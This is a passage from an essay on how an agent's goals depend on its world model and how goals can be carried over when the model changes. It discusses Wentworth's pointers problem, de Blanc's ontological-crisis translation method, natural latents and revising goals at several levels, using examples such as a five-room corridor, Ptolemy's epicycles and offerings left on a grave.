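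This is because the goals in the theorem refer to the hidden states, so an agent has to know about those states to choose well between goals, even if it never finds out whether it has succeeded. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent in this featureless world could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about it. What an agent has to model therefore depends on what its goals refer to.

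People's goals mostly refer to things that they don't observe directly. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that what people value is a function of the latent variables in their own models of the world. A woman whose daughter lives abroad wants her daughter to be happy. She doesn't just want cheerful letters, which her daughter might fake, and she doesn't just want to believe that her daughter is happy. In her model, happiness is a hidden cause of the letters, and her goal is about that cause. If u is her utility function and X stands for the hidden variables of her model M, then she chooses the action a with the highest

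E[u(X) | do(a), M],

where "do(a)" means that she takes the action rather than merely observing it.

Nothing in this formula connects X to anything outside the model. Usually X does correspond to something, which is why her goal makes sense to other people. But the formula would work just as well if X were the position of Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist. Wentworth is concerned with how to give a person's goals to an AI system whose model has different variables. The system would need to identify which of its variables, if any, the person's goals refer to.

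Goals and concepts depend on each other. The woman can state her goal only because she has the concept of happiness, and she has that concept partly because it helps with her goals. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes part of this point when it notes that models represent different parts of the world, at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions. But what is useful for a decision depends on a goal, and the agent has to state that goal in terms of some model.

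### When the model changes

The circle matters in practice when an agent replaces its model. Peter de Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), considers an agent whose utility function assigns numbers to the states of its old model. When the agent adopts a better model with different states, the old function doesn't apply to them.

De Blanc's proposal is to look for a translation between the two models. For finite models, he looks for a pair of probabilistic mappings, φ from old states to new ones and ψ from new states to old ones. A good translation preserves behaviour. If the agent translates an old state into the new model, takes an action there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would by taking that action in the old model. The method measures mismatches by KL divergence and picks the mappings that make them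 as small as possible. The new utility of a state x is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by how strongly x corresponds to each old state y:

U′(x) = Σ ψ(y | x) U(y).

Suppose an agent believes it lives in a corridor with four rooms, and it assigns a utility of 1 to being in the last room and 0 to being in any other. Then it learns that there are five rooms. The end rooms are easy to match between the two models, because walking into the end wall has no effect in either. The fourth of the five rooms has no exact counterpart. If the agent translates it as three parts "third room" to one part "last room", the fourth room gets a utility of 1/4. The agent now mildly likes a room that isn't at the end of the corridor, although it previously valued only the last room.

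Translation by behaviour can work very well. In Ptolemy's astronomy, Mars moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around the Earth on a larger circle. An astronomer might have spent years trying to measure that epicycle. Kepler's model has no epicycle and instead uses the Earth's own motion around the Sun to explain why Mars sometimes appears to move backwards. Ptolemy made the epicycle's radius about 0.66 times that of the larger circle, and the Earth's orbit is about 0.66 times the size of Mars's. The astronomer had therefore been measuring the relative size of the two orbits under a different description, and he could carry on.

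Suppose a man leaves food on his grandparents' grave every evening because he wants their spirits to be content. In his model, the spirits come at night and eat the food. Later he stops believing in spirits. In his new model, the local foxes behave most like the spirits did. If the translation matches the spirits to the foxes, his new goal is to keep the foxes content. He would probably reject this. De Blanc's method picks the best available match and has no test for whether that match is good enough. It also preserves only how things behave, which may not be why the man cared about the spirits. De Blanc suggested studying how people resolve such crises.

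### Ways out of the circle

One response is that the world itself determines some abstractions, so any good model has to contain them. If an agent's goal concerns one of these, changing models does little harm to the goal. Natural latents are the best candidates, because an agent can recover them from any other latent variable that makes the same parts of the world independent once its value is known. For example, an engineer who wants to keep a boiler at a certain temperature could replace the old theory that heat is a fluid with the modern one without rethinking his goal.

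But the guarantee holds only when both models make the same predictions about those parts, and people usually replace a model because it predicted something wrongly. The guarantee is more useful when the two models predict the same ordinary observations but explain them differently, as Ptolemy's and Kepler's largely do. It doesn't help with spirits, because a good model doesn't have to include them.

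A second response is to revise goals together with the model. People hold goals at several levels. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* gives the example of someone who wants to see her family, so decides to go to Chicago, so books a flight. Lower-level goals can also affect higher-level ones, since trouble with the booking may make her reconsider the trip. If her family has moved to Boston, she drops the goal of going to Chicago and easily finds a replacement, because she still wants to see them. Goal-models are supposed to include this structure, which utility functions leave out.

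This kind of revision makes the circle look much less vicious. An agent would have a serious problem if it had to choose all its goals and all its abstractions at once, each on the basis of the other. In practice, its current goals influence which abstractions it learns next, and those abstractions let it state goals it couldn't state before. The difficulty comes when a goal near the top loses its object, because the agent must then judge possible replacements by its remaining goals, which may not favour any one of them.

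The process also needs a starting point, which selection from outside can provide. Natural selection gave the salt-starved rats both the tendency to value salt and the brain circuit that registers its taste, without needing any concept of salt. A thermostat's designer likewise makes its sensor and dial use the same scale of degrees. This explains how an agent can begin with goals and abstractions that fit each other. It doesn't explain what the agent should do once it has outgrown them, and selection may have favoured a goal for an effect that the agent doesn't care about.

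The man at the graveside would get little help from knowing why evolution made people attached to their grandparents or which variables every good model of the graveyard contains. He might do better to ask why he wanted the spirits to be content. If he finds that he mostly wanted to honour two people he loved, he can go on tending the grave, with or without the food, but he has no reason to go back if he was mostly afraid of what the spirits would do to him.
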